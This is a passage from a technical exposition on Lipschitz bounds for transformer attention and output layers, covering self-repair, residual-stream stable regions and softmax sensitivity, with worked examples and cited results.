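|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, −1 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0, 10, −10 | 0.034 | 0.67 | 67 |
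| 0, 100, −100 | 0.33 | 57.5 | 5,750 |

When tokens are ten times as far apart, the same small change to the input shifts about ten times as much attention weight, and each unit of weight moves between values ten times as far apart. The output change therefore grows by a factor of nearly 100.

The problem disappears if the other tokens are fixed and only the query changes. The changes in any two scores then differ by at most the distance the query moves times the largest distance between two keys, divided by √d, so the Lipschitz constant is finite for any finite set of tokens. *Measure Neural Mappings* (2026) proves a version for a distribution of tokens, which may include arbitrarily distant ones. Attention is globally Lipschitz in its query if the distribution is strongly sub-Gaussian, a condition that limits how widely the tokens can spread even after softmax reweights them.

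Kim and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which scores two tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key instead of the dot product that most transformers still use. If queries and keys also share one matrix, this form of attention has a global Lipschitz constant. In a small language-modelling test, sharing the matrix reduced accuracy slightly, but the model trained stably at 18 layers under a fixed learning rate, while the standard version failed beyond 10.

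### What bounded inputs restore

Dot-product attention has continuous derivatives, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant on any closed, bounded set of inputs. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as locally but not globally Lipschitz. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) derives a finite constant for bounded inputs of a fixed length.

Transformers meet the first condition by design. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that normalisation places every token vector on an ellipsoid whose size depends only on learned parameters. In a trained model, the tokens that reach an attention layer therefore cannot be arbitrarily far apart, whereas the proof by Kim and colleagues relies on tokens that are. But a finite Lipschitz constant may still be too large to be useful, as Kim and colleagues warned, and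 it may depend on sequence length.

To see how large it gets, let R be the greatest length of a token vector, W the value matrix, and B the product of the query and key matrices divided by √d, so that the score between tokens i and j is xᵢᵀBxⱼ. Double bars around a matrix mean the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For n tokens, Castin and colleagues proved that

Lipschitz constant ≤ √3 · ‖W‖ · √(‖B‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

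For long inputs this grows in proportion to √n. A nearly identical bound holds for masked attention.

The growth comes partly from how the theorem measures change. It combines the changes at all n positions into one length, the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. Suppose 10,000 positions all put their full weight on the same token, and that token's value vector moves by a distance of 1 while the attention weights stay the same. Each head output then moves by 1, so the combined change is √10,000, or 100.

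Castin and colleagues used this kind of arrangement, with one token apart from n − 1 identical ones, to show that the √n rate is unavoidable. When W is the identity, the Lipschitz constant is at least √(n − 1) times the attention weight from each identical token to the lone one. With the token vector lengths and matrices they found in BERT and GPT-2, that weight can be almost exactly 1 at any realistic text length.

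The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate but differ in size. With W as the identity, ‖B‖R² = 100 and n = 100, the upper bound is about 3,470 and the lower bound about 10. Castin and colleagues also derived an upper bound that does not depend on sequence length, but it contains the factor exp(2‖B‖R²), which is e²⁰⁰ in this example.

The local constant can be small even for long inputs. For example, it is 1 at any length if all the tokens are identical and W is the identity. Castin and colleagues computed the local constant of individual attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. In BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, it grew roughly with the fourth root of length. At that rate, a text 16 times as long has twice the constant, compared with four times at the worst-case rate.

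In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the constant sometimes grew faster than √n. Castin and colleagues attribute this to longer inputs having larger token vectors after normalisation, so R grew with n. They conclude that on real data the constant grows at least as fast as the fourth root of n. However, the passages were short, and the rate could differ at thousands of tokens.

### Separating the values from the redistribution

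These bounds give a single number for the whole layer and do not show how much of it comes from attention weights moving. Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a local bound that keeps this part separate. Let A be the table of attention weights, with one row for each query, and X the table of token vectors, with one row for each token. Then

local Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W‖ · ( ‖A‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖B‖ m )

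where m is the largest stretch factor of the softmax Jacobian at any query position.

For very small changes, the two terms in the brackets correspond to the two sums in the earlier split of the head-output change. The term ‖A‖ covers the change in the value vectors while the attention weights stay fixed. It is 1 when every query attends equally to every token and reaches its maximum of √n when all queries attend only to the same single token, as in the example with 10,000 positions.

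The other term covers redistribution. Its factors follow the change through the head:

- ‖B‖ and one factor of ‖X‖ convert a change in a token into a change in scores. Each score is a product of two tokens, so the effect of moving one of them depends on the size of the other.
- m converts the change in scores into a change in weights.
- The remaining factor of ‖X‖, together with ‖W‖ outside the brackets, converts the change in weights into a change in head outputs.
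- The 2 is there because every token acts both as a query and as a key.

To estimate m, Yudin and colleagues use only the largest weight a₁ and the second-largest weight a₂ in each row. They prove that the softmax stretch factor for ordinary length satisfies

stretch factor ≤ a₁ (1 − a₁ + a₂) ≤ 1/2

They published this limit of 1/2 before Nair extended it to every p-norm and proved that it is the smallest possible. With two tokens, the middle expression equals the exact value, 2a(1 − a). The expression is small when nearly all the weight is on one token, because 1 − a₁ + a₂ is then close to zero, and when attention is nearly uniform over many tokens, because a₁ is then close to zero. It is largest when two tokens each have half the weight.

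For the earlier weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the estimate is 0.386 and the exact stretch factor is 0.371. Yudin and colleagues found similar accuracy in ViT-L, a vision transformer, on ImageNet photographs:

| Estimate of the softmax stretch factor | Mean relative error |
|---|---|
| a₁(1 − a₁ + a₂) | 0.035 |
| Largest row sum, 2a(1 − a), as in Nair's proof | 0.85 |
| Largest weight, a₁ | 20.19 |

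The largest weight is a poor estimate when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, because the head is then insensitive to small changes in its input but the largest weight is close to 1. For weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the estimate is 0.99, which is 50 times the true value. The row sum is exact for two tokens but about twice too large when many tokens share the weight equally.

An error of 3.5% in m does not make the full bound accurate to 3.5%. The bound multiplies several worst cases together, although the input change that disturbs the scores most may move weight only between similar values. Consider n identical tokens of length R. Attention is uniform, so ‖A‖ is 1 and m is 1/n. But ‖X‖² is nR², which cancels the small m, and the bound becomes

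‖W‖ · (1 + 2R²‖B‖)

The true local constant is ‖W‖, because identical tokens have identical value vectors and redistributing attention among them doesn't change the output. With R²‖B‖ = 100, the bound is 201 times this constant. Like the norm bound, it is loose because it uses the lengths of vectors instead of the distances between them.

This example also limits what we can conclude from nearly uniform attention. A small m reduces the redistribution term only if ‖X‖² does not grow to match it, and ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to the number of tokens. When that happens, the full bound can grow faster with length than the one by Castin and colleagues. Yudin and colleagues therefore also give a version for tokens no longer than R:

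local Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W‖ · √n · (1 + 2R²‖B‖)

In the case with n = 100 and ‖B‖R² = 100, this gives 2,010 instead of 3,470. The factor √n again comes from combining all positions. The same argument bounds the head output at a single position without √n, so a longer prompt does not by itself make one position more sensitive. The combined bound still matters because later layers take input from all positions.

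Yudin and colleagues also compared bounds for the vision part of Qwen3-VL-4B, using 1,500 tokens per image. Their bound was lower than the two earlier bounds they tested. They did not compute the true constants, which would have taken too much computation, so the comparison doesn't show how loose their bound is.

If the redistribution term matters, reducing it should make a model's predictions more stable. Yudin and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on their estimate of m while fine-tuning a vision transformer to classify small photographs. They then attacked the model with pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes but too small for a person to notice. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the penalty raised accuracy under one such attack from 12.9% to 19.0% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9% to 89.0%. On the ten-class CIFAR-10, accuracy under the same attack was almost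 unchanged, at 19.7% without the penalty and 19.3% with it. A variant of the penalty that encourages attention to spread over at least ten tokens raised that accuracy to 26.4%.

The CIFAR-100 result fits the idea that unstable attention contributes to unstable predictions. But fine-tuning with a penalty can change every matrix in the model, so the gain may not come from steadier attention alone.

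### Output change without redistribution, and the reverse

All these theorems bound output change in terms of input change. In the proofs, redistribution is one of the ways a change in input affects the output, but neither the bound by Castin and colleagues nor the one by Yudin and colleagues has the form "output change ≤ C × redistribution". The size of the input change limits both redistribution and output change, but that doesn't mean they rise and fall together.

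The output can change even when attention weights do not. In BERT and the GPT-2 model that Castin and colleagues tested, a token vector has 768 entries and each head's key matrix reduces it to 64, so at least 704 independent directions leave the token's key in that head unchanged. If a token vector changes along one of these directions, every other position gives the token the same attention weight, but its value vector can still change because it comes from a different matrix.

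Attention can also change while the output stays the same, either because weight shifts between identical value vectors or because the two sums in the split cancel. For example, a head that gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 to the values 0 and 1 outputs 0.5. A new input shifts a quarter of the weight from the first value to the second, making the weights 0.25 and 0.75, and changes the values to 0 and 2/3. The redistribution contributes +0.25 and the change in values contributes −0.25, so the output is still 0.5.

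## How later layers absorb or amplify the change

If redistributing attention changes a head's output at one position, the vector that the head adds to the residual stream there changes by Δ. How much the logits change depends on what the later layers do with Δ.

### Direct and indirect paths

Because later layers only add to the residual stream, Δ can reach the output layer on its own. Let S be the scale by which the final normalisation divides, and u the fixed vector whose dot product with the result gives a token's logit. If every later layer adds exactly what it added before, and S stays the same, the logit changes by

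direct effect = u · Δ / S

The direct effect is linear in Δ, so doubling Δ doubles it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses two more terms from causal inference. The total effect is the change in the logit when everything after the head can change in response, and the indirect effect is the part that comes through later components.

Only components at the final position, where the model predicts the next token, directly affect that prediction. A redistribution at an earlier position can affect it only through an attention head in a later layer, because nothing else moves information between positions. In a heatmap with 1,000 rows, one for each query position, 999 rows show attention that has no direct effect on the next token.

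In a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of removing a component was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. One might expect the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a component also deprives later components of an input.

### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. The experiment replaced the output of one whole attention layer with that layer's output on a different prompt, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. In one example, the attention layer at 20 contributed more after layer 18's output was replaced. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward layers,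 which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less when the output of the attention layer that had raised it was replaced.

At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a direct effect of −1 became a total effect of about −0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Replacing early layers had a large total effect but almost no direct effect. Direct effects therefore overstate the importance of middle layers and understate that of early ones.

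Erasure and backup can both make the effect of removing a component smaller than its direct contribution to the output. In erasure, a later component subtracts part of what an earlier one wrote. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later layer subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. In backup, a later head contributes little while the original head is active but supplies the same information when the original is removed.

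Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens with Pythia-1B. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a head that supported the correct token raised that token's logit. For some heads with large direct effects, they saw no clear correlation between the direct effect on a token and the change in its logit. This counts against the statistical claim, since even a known change in a head's contribution may be a poor predictor of the output on a given token.

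Part of the repair needs no later head or neuron. If removing a head makes the final residual vector shorter, normalisation divides by a smaller scale S′ and so enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · old logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a token has a logit of 15, and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head shrinks the scale by about 2% (S/S′ = 1.02), the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation offsets more than half of the loss. Conversely, a redistribution that lengthens the final vector shrinks every existing logit, which could add to the loss.

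Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Much of the gap is probably due to the different interventions. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's output, while Ahmad and colleagues moved a neuron between two values it takes on natural text, a change that doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

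Attention redistribution usually alters a head's output without removing it, so graded experiments like this one are closer to the case at issue. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on a statement to their value on its opposite-verdict twin, and measured what later components contributed at each step. Within that range, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

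contribution = baseline + γ · λ

Here λ runs from 1, the normal state, to −1, the fully swapped state. γ is a fixed number for each component, and a negative γ means the component opposes the neurons' signal. Of 81 later components the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The response levelled off beyond the natural range.

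On this account, the opposition is present before anyone intervenes, and a small change in the signal gets a proportionally small correction. A linear prediction can then work if its slope includes the effect of the later components. But the researchers chose components whose output vectors favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the 52 to 16 split may not hold for components in general.

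### Compensation in larger models

The amount of compensation to expect also depends on model size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Some attention heads retrieve the right name and raise its logit. Others, called copy-suppression heads, lower the logit of a name that the model is already set to predict. The score is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

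The researchers removed the strongest retrieval heads and accounted for the whole gap between the direct loss and the loss in the score:

output loss = direct loss − weaker suppression − backup response − normalisation

In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Other heads and feed-forward layers contributed 0.51, weaker suppression contributed 0.32, and normalisation accounted for the rest. In a comparison of six Pythia models at a direct loss of 0.5 logits, the smallest (410 million parameters) restored about 0.55 and ended slightly above its original score, while the largest (12 billion) restored only about a quarter of the loss.

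In a further test, Gupta and colleagues froze the main backup heads at their original outputs, then froze the copy-suppression heads as well. The figures are in logits, and a negative loss means the score rose.

| Model | Direct loss | Output loss, nothing frozen | Backup heads frozen | Backup and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
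| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In Pythia-2.8B, freezing both groups of heads made the output loss twice the direct loss. The unfrozen parts of the network were therefore amplifying the damage, and the frozen heads had been counteracting that amplification. A head's removal can cause large responses in opposite directions that are not visible in the net effect.

These results come from one task with templated sentences, and the trend with size was not perfectly smooth. Gupta and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues worked with models released in 2024 or earlier. If compensation keeps shrinking with size, more of a change in one head should reach the output in today's largest models, but neither group tested this.

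### Cancellation by the next layer

Compensation also occurs in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of normal text. In five of seven model families, the vectors from adjacent layers tended to partly oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two layers add vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one added. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

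Feed-forward layers do most of this cancelling. Their outputs tended to oppose both the attention output just before them and the previous feed-forward output, whereas attention outputs tended to reinforce one another. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution up or down, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank almost linearly.

Whether a later layer absorbs or amplifies a change depends strongly on the change's direction. This was measured in Llama 3.1 8B by approximating a layer with a matrix that gives its response to small changes in its input. Along certain directions, the response is λ times the change, so the part of the change along that direction leaves the layer multiplied by 1 + λ. Among the strongest directions in the previous layer's output, λ clustered near −1 and near 0.5. A change along a direction with λ near −1 almost vanishes after one layer, while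 a change of the same length along a direction with λ near 0.5 grows by about half. We therefore can't predict from the length of Δ whether the next layer will absorb or amplify it.

Feed-forward networks can also alter how much each input token counts. They receive vectors in which attention has already mixed several tokens, and their non-linear function can strengthen one token's share and weaken another's. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, extended their earlier length-based measure to follow these shares through the rest of the transformer layer in BERT and GPT-2. They scored each step as one minus the rank correlation between the shares before and after it. The feed-forward network scored 0.21 on average in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2.

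The surrounding steps then undid much of that change. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward network was more than twice as long as the network's output, so adding the two brought the shares back towards what they had been. Normalisation undid more of the change, because its learned scale shrinks the few unusually large entries through which the network affected the shares. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of entries with the smallest learned scale, the network's scores fell to 0.09 and 0.02. In these two small models, the rest of the layer mostly preserves the mixture of tokens that attention produces. This gives some support to heatmaps corrected for vector length, though it concerns the tokens' shares and not the logits.

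### Stable regions

The responses so far were roughly proportional to the change, at least for moderate changes to one component. Larger moves can behave quite differently. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded the residual vector after the first layer at the last position, calling the vectors A and B. They then ran the first prompt again with that vector replaced by

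A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. At each step they measured how far the final residual vector, just before the output layer, had moved from its original value. The models were OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion.

For pairs of prompts with different meanings, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in" instead of "very", the output barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again. The difference in logits between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. For near-synonymous pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output of the smallest Qwen2 model changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions separated by narrow boundaries, and that small moves within a region have little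 effect on the output.

Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books. The jump became steeper in larger models and later in training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. When they replaced the vector after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump.

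On a curve with this shape, linear prediction can greatly underestimate or overestimate the output change, depending on where the slope is measured. Suppose the output change is 1 / (1 + exp(−20(α − 0.5))), which rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as α goes from 0 to 1, mostly around α = 0.5. The slope at α = 0 is about 0.0009, so a linear prediction from there gives a total change of 0.0009, when the true change is about 1. The slope at α = 0.5 is 5, which gives a prediction about five times too large.

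A rank correlation could still hold along a single path, because a longer move never produces a smaller change on such a curve. It is less likely to hold across prompts, because a small redistribution near a boundary can change the output more than a large one in the middle of a region, and attention weights do not show where the boundaries are. However, the experiment moved the whole residual vector towards that of another prompt. A change in one head is usually much smaller, so it may often stay within one region, but these curves do not show how often.

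### Bounds for the whole network

An upper bound avoids the need to know where the boundaries are, because it covers the worst case. Current models normalise the stream before each attention or feed-forward block and add the block's result afterwards. If a block together with its normalisation has a Lipschitz constant of C, a change of length 1 in the stream passes straight through and can also produce a change of length C in what the block adds. The combined constant is at most 1 + C. Over m blocks, the constants multiply:

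(1 + C)ᵐ = 1 + mC + ½m(m − 1)C² + …

The product is therefore also a sum over paths. The 1 is the direct path, mC covers the paths through one later block, and the remaining terms cover paths through two or more. The bound assumes that every path carries as much as it can and that all paths push the output in the same direction. In self-repair and cancellation, paths push in opposite directions, so the bound can't account for them.

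*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) avoids the √n growth of the earlier single-layer bounds by measuring a change by its size at the most affected position. Averaging by attention never increases this measure, because a weighted average of vectors can't be longer than the longest of them. The bound for each layer therefore no longer depends on the number of tokens.

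Emadi's bound for attention uses the same product w(1 − w) that limited the total variation distance earlier, where w is the total weight on a group of positions. It enters through the factor

θ = 4 · max w(1 − w)

with the maximum taken over all possible groups. θ is 0 when one position has all the weight, and 1 when the positions can form two groups with half the weight each. For the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it is 0.88. In GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters, Emadi found that θ stayed at about 1 throughout training, so attention did not become concentrated enough to tighten the bound.

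The main difficulty is still that the layers' Lipschitz constants multiply. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the vector's entries, with a small constant ε to prevent division by zero, so its Lipschitz constant can be as large as the largest learned scale divided by √ε. Emadi's models have 36 layers, or 72 blocks. The table gives the product of the blocks' constants, assuming that the learned scale is 1 and that each block without its normalisation has a constant of 1. The first row uses ε = 10⁻⁵ and covers every possible input. The other rows apply only near inputs whose residual vectors have the given standard deviation throughout.

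| Standard deviation | C | Bound for 72 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 316 | about 10¹⁸⁰ |
| 1 | 1 | about 5 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 960 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 2 |

A factor of 10²¹ is too large to rule anything out. To guarantee that the final residual vector moves by less than 1, Δ would have to be shorter than 10⁻²¹, far below the rounding error of the arithmetic models run on. The factor in the last row would be a useful constraint, but even a block constant of 1 is generous. In the earlier example of identical tokens, the single-layer bound was 201, and the standard deviation would have to be about 20,000 to bring that down to the last row's constant.

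Emadi uses the theory to explain which designs train stably, not to certify outputs. For training stability, the direct path matters more than the size of the product. In models that normalise before each block, the derivative of the final stream with respect to an earlier one contains the identity, which corresponds to the 1 in the expansion above. The original design normalises after each block, so every path passes through every later normalisation, and even the direct path rescales Δ at each step.

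## The Lipschitz assumption on the output layer

After the last block, the output layer turns the final residual vector into probabilities for the next token. Proofs about transformers often assume that if this vector moves by a distance δ, the prediction moves by at most L · δ, for some fixed number L. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) states this assumption explicitly in a proof about how much padding in a prompt can change the probability of an output token.

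For the output layers in common use the assumption is true, and L can be worked out from the model's weights.

### From the final vector to the logits

Suppose the final vector x has d entries and the model uses RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides x by the scale

S = √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

where ε is the same small constant as before, such as 10⁻⁵. RMSNorm then multiplies each entry by a learned number. We can merge those numbers into the matrix that follows, which gives every token t a fixed readout vector uₜ:

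logit of t = uₜ · x / S

If x changes by a small vector Δ, then

change in x/S ≈ (1/S) · (Δ − x (x · Δ) / (dS²))

The part of Δ at right angles to x is divided by S. The part along x is divided by S and then multiplied by ε/S², which is 1/100,000 when S is 1. The result therefore depends on the final vector's direction and hardly at all on its length. Layer normalisation also removes any change that is equal in all entries, because it subtracts the mean.

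The largest stretch factor is 1/S, so long vectors are less sensitive than short ones. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) prove the same limit in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, with the largest learned number in place of 1. They use it to explain why trained models give a few tokens extremely long vectors. Those tokens are mostly at the start of the text, and the position that predicts the next token is usually elsewhere, so it seldom has this lower sensitivity.

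S can't fall below √ε, which gives the global constant of 316 mentioned earlier for ε = 10⁻⁵. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) gives a constant √d times larger because it adds ε to the sum of the squared entries instead of their mean. Kim and colleagues also showed that layer normalisation is Lipschitz when ε is positive, though they call their constant loose.

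The logit of token t changes by at most the length of uₜ times the change in x/S. *EntroPrefill* (2026), a paper on pruning retrieved text from prompts, uses this reasoning to calculate its output constant, multiplying the length of the longest row of the output matrix by the Lipschitz constant of the final normalisation.

Lengths overstate the effect here, as they did for value vectors. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities alone, so only differences between logit changes matter. Let r be the gap between the largest and the smallest logit change, and U the largest distance between any two readout vectors. Then

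r ≤ U · ‖Δ‖ / S

For a change that isn't tiny, S must be the smallest scale on the straight line from the old final vector to the new one. Somasundaram and colleagues use the same argument with the roles reversed. They hold the final vector fixed and ask how far a training update to the output matrix can move the probabilities.

### From logits to probabilities

The softmax in the output layer obeys the limit already derived for attention weights, r/4. For large changes we can tighten it. If a group of tokens has total probability w, its odds, w / (1 − w), can grow or shrink by a factor of at most exp(r). The group gains the most probability when its odds go from exp(−r/2) to exp(r/2), and that gain is tanh(r/4). Therefore

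TV(p, p′) ≤ tanh(r/4) ≤ r/4

If no logit changes by more than m, then r is at most 2m, and

TV(p, p′) ≤ m/2

So total variation distance is at most half the largest logit change. The simple version is nearly exact for small changes and useless for large ones:

| Largest logit change m | m/2 | tanh(m/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.99 |

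Somasundaram and colleagues prove that the upper bound tanh(r/4) can't be improved. For any set of logit changes, some starting logits bring the total variation distance arbitrarily close to this bound.

The average size of the logit changes is a much worse predictor. Somasundaram and colleagues applied three sets of logit changes to the same starting distribution over 32 outcomes. Two sets had a root-mean-square size of 1, but the one with a gap r of 4 reshaped the distribution, while the one with a gap of 2 barely altered it. The third set was half as large on average but also had a gap of 4, and it still moved a substantial amount of probability.

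Some proofs bound log-probabilities instead. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. If no logit changes by more than m, neither term does, so the log-probability changes by at most 2m. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* uses this step. The bound limits the factor by which each token's probability can change, so it is also useful for rare tokens, for which a bound on total variation is very weak.

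### The joined bound for a one-layer model

We can now connect attention weights to probabilities. Suppose an experimenter redistributes a share T of one head's weight at the last position, and let D be the largest distance between two of the head's value vectors after its output matrix. By the distance bound, the final residual vector moves by at most T · D. Putting the pieces together,

TV(p, p′) ≤ U · D · T / (4S)

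The constant for the output layer alone is L = U / (4S). With U = 4, D = 2 and S = 1, the bound is 2T, so moving 2% of the attention weight shifts at most 4% of the probability. If S is 0.1 instead, moving the same 2% could shift up to 40%.

The inequality relies on several conditions:

- The experimenter changes only the attention weights. If the input changes too, the value vectors change, and so may the vector that bypasses attention.
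- T is the redistribution at the position that makes the prediction. In a one-layer model, attention at other positions can't affect that prediction.
- Only one head changes. If several do, T · D becomes the sum of that product over the heads.
- Nothing except the residual addition comes between attention and the output layer. If a feed-forward block follows, and it has a Lipschitz constant of C including its normalisation, the bound grows by a factor of 1 + C.
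- S is a lower limit on the scale along the whole path between the two final vectors.
- The model applies softmax to the logits as they are. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit, and so doubles the bound.

*A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) applies the norm bound to a head that keeps only its k largest weights and rescales them. Multiplying that bound by the output layer's Lipschitz constant then bounds the change in the probabilities.

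With more layers, the bound is also multiplied by the constants of all the later blocks. In an earlier example, the product for 72 blocks reached about 10²¹, and no realistic output constant would be small enough to offset that.

### One redistribution, three different outcomes

In the earlier three-token example, moving 0.3 of the weight from token 1 to token 3 changed the head output from (0.8, 0.8) to (0.5, 2.0). Suppose the model has no normalisation and chooses between two answers, A and B. The logit of A is the dot product of A's readout vector with the head output, and the logit of B is a constant.

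With the readout vector (4, 1), the logit of A changes by 4 × (−0.3) + 1 × 1.2 = 0. With (−1, 4), it changes by 0.3 + 4.8 = 5.1. Both readout vectors have length √17, so the bound for each is √17 × 0.3 × √17 = 5.1, which the second readout attains.

| Readout vector of A | Logit of B | Logit of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 0 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 0.982 → 0.982 |
| (−1, 4) | 0 | 2.4 → 7.5 | 0.917 → 0.999 |
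| (−1, 4) | 5 | 2.4 → 7.5 | 0.069 → 0.924 |

The attention weights change in the same way in all three rows. In the first row, the output does not change. In the second, the logit rises a lot, but A was already likely, so its probability rises by only 0.08. In the third, A's probability rises by 0.86 and the answer switches from B to A.

Normalisation changes which readouts are unaffected. If we add RMSNorm with a negligible ε, the head output (0.8, 0.8) becomes (1, 1) and (0.5, 2.0) becomes about (0.34, 1.37). The logit for the readout (4, 1) then falls from 5.0 to 2.7, because the new vector is longer and normalisation scales down both its components. But the readout (0.57, 1) now gives about 1.57 before and after.

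The Lipschitz assumption gives only an upper bound on output change, so it can't show that an output must change. For example, a model that ignores its input and always returns the same probabilities satisfies the assumption with L = 0.

A lower bound would need a minimum response at every step. The weight must move between value vectors whose contributions don't cancel, as the cone condition ensures for some deletions. The resulting change must have a component perpendicular to the final vector, or normalisation removes nearly all of it. The readout vectors must differ along that component, which is probably the easiest requirement to meet because vocabularies usually contain many more tokens than the residual stream has entries. Finally, the tokens whose logits shift must have some probability to gain or lose. By the earlier w(1 − w) rule, a group with a probability of 0.001 gains only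 about 0.0001 when its logits rise by 0.1 relative to the rest. In a deeper model, the later layers must also not cancel the change before it reaches the output.

Predicting the size of an output change takes more than the constant L, because L discards direction. Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, keep the direction. To decide which tokens to evict, they compute the change that each eviction makes to the attention outputs, add these changes up over the layers, and pass the sum through the output layer's own derivative:

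estimated logit change = (output matrix) · (Jacobian of the final normalisation) · (summed change)

This estimate uses only the direct path. When Hwang and colleagues also left out the normalisation's Jacobian, treating that step as if it did nothing, the compressed models scored worse on every metric in the comparison.

### When the top answer cannot change

If no logit changes by more than m, the gap between any two logits shrinks by at most 2m. The top answer therefore stays the same whenever m is less than half the margin between the top two logits.

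Using the gap r avoids some of the slack. No difference between two logits can change by more than r, so r < margin is enough. For the one-layer model, this becomes a limit on how much attention can move safely:

T < margin · S / (U · D)

With the earlier values of U = 4, D = 2 and S = 1, if the margin is 2, redistributing less than a quarter of the head's weight cannot change the answer.

In the third row of the table, the margin is 5 − 2.4 = 2.6, and U and D are both √17. Without normalisation, we replace S with 1, so the limit is 2.6 / 17, or about 0.15. The answer does switch at that point if weight keeps moving from token 1 to token 3. In the second row, the limit is 0.14 and we moved 0.3, but the answer stayed the same because the shift favoured the token that was already ahead. Exceeding the limit therefore does not show whether the answer will change.

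The condition covers only the choice of the top token, not the probabilities that a model may sample from.

### One symbol in a long input

The best-known use of a Lipschitz output layer is in a theorem about what transformers cannot do. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) considers parity, the task of telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Flipping any single bit changes the correct answer. A recurrent network can solve the task by keeping one bit of memory and flipping it whenever it reads a one.

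Hahn's lemma concerns a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed weights. If one symbol other than the last changes in an input of length n, the final vector at the last position changes by at most a constant divided by n.

The argument starts from the attention scores. The vectors in the model have bounded length, so every score lies between −A and A for some number A. The most weight that a position can then receive is

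exp(A) / (exp(A) + (n − 1) · exp(−A)) ≤ exp(2A) / (n − 1)

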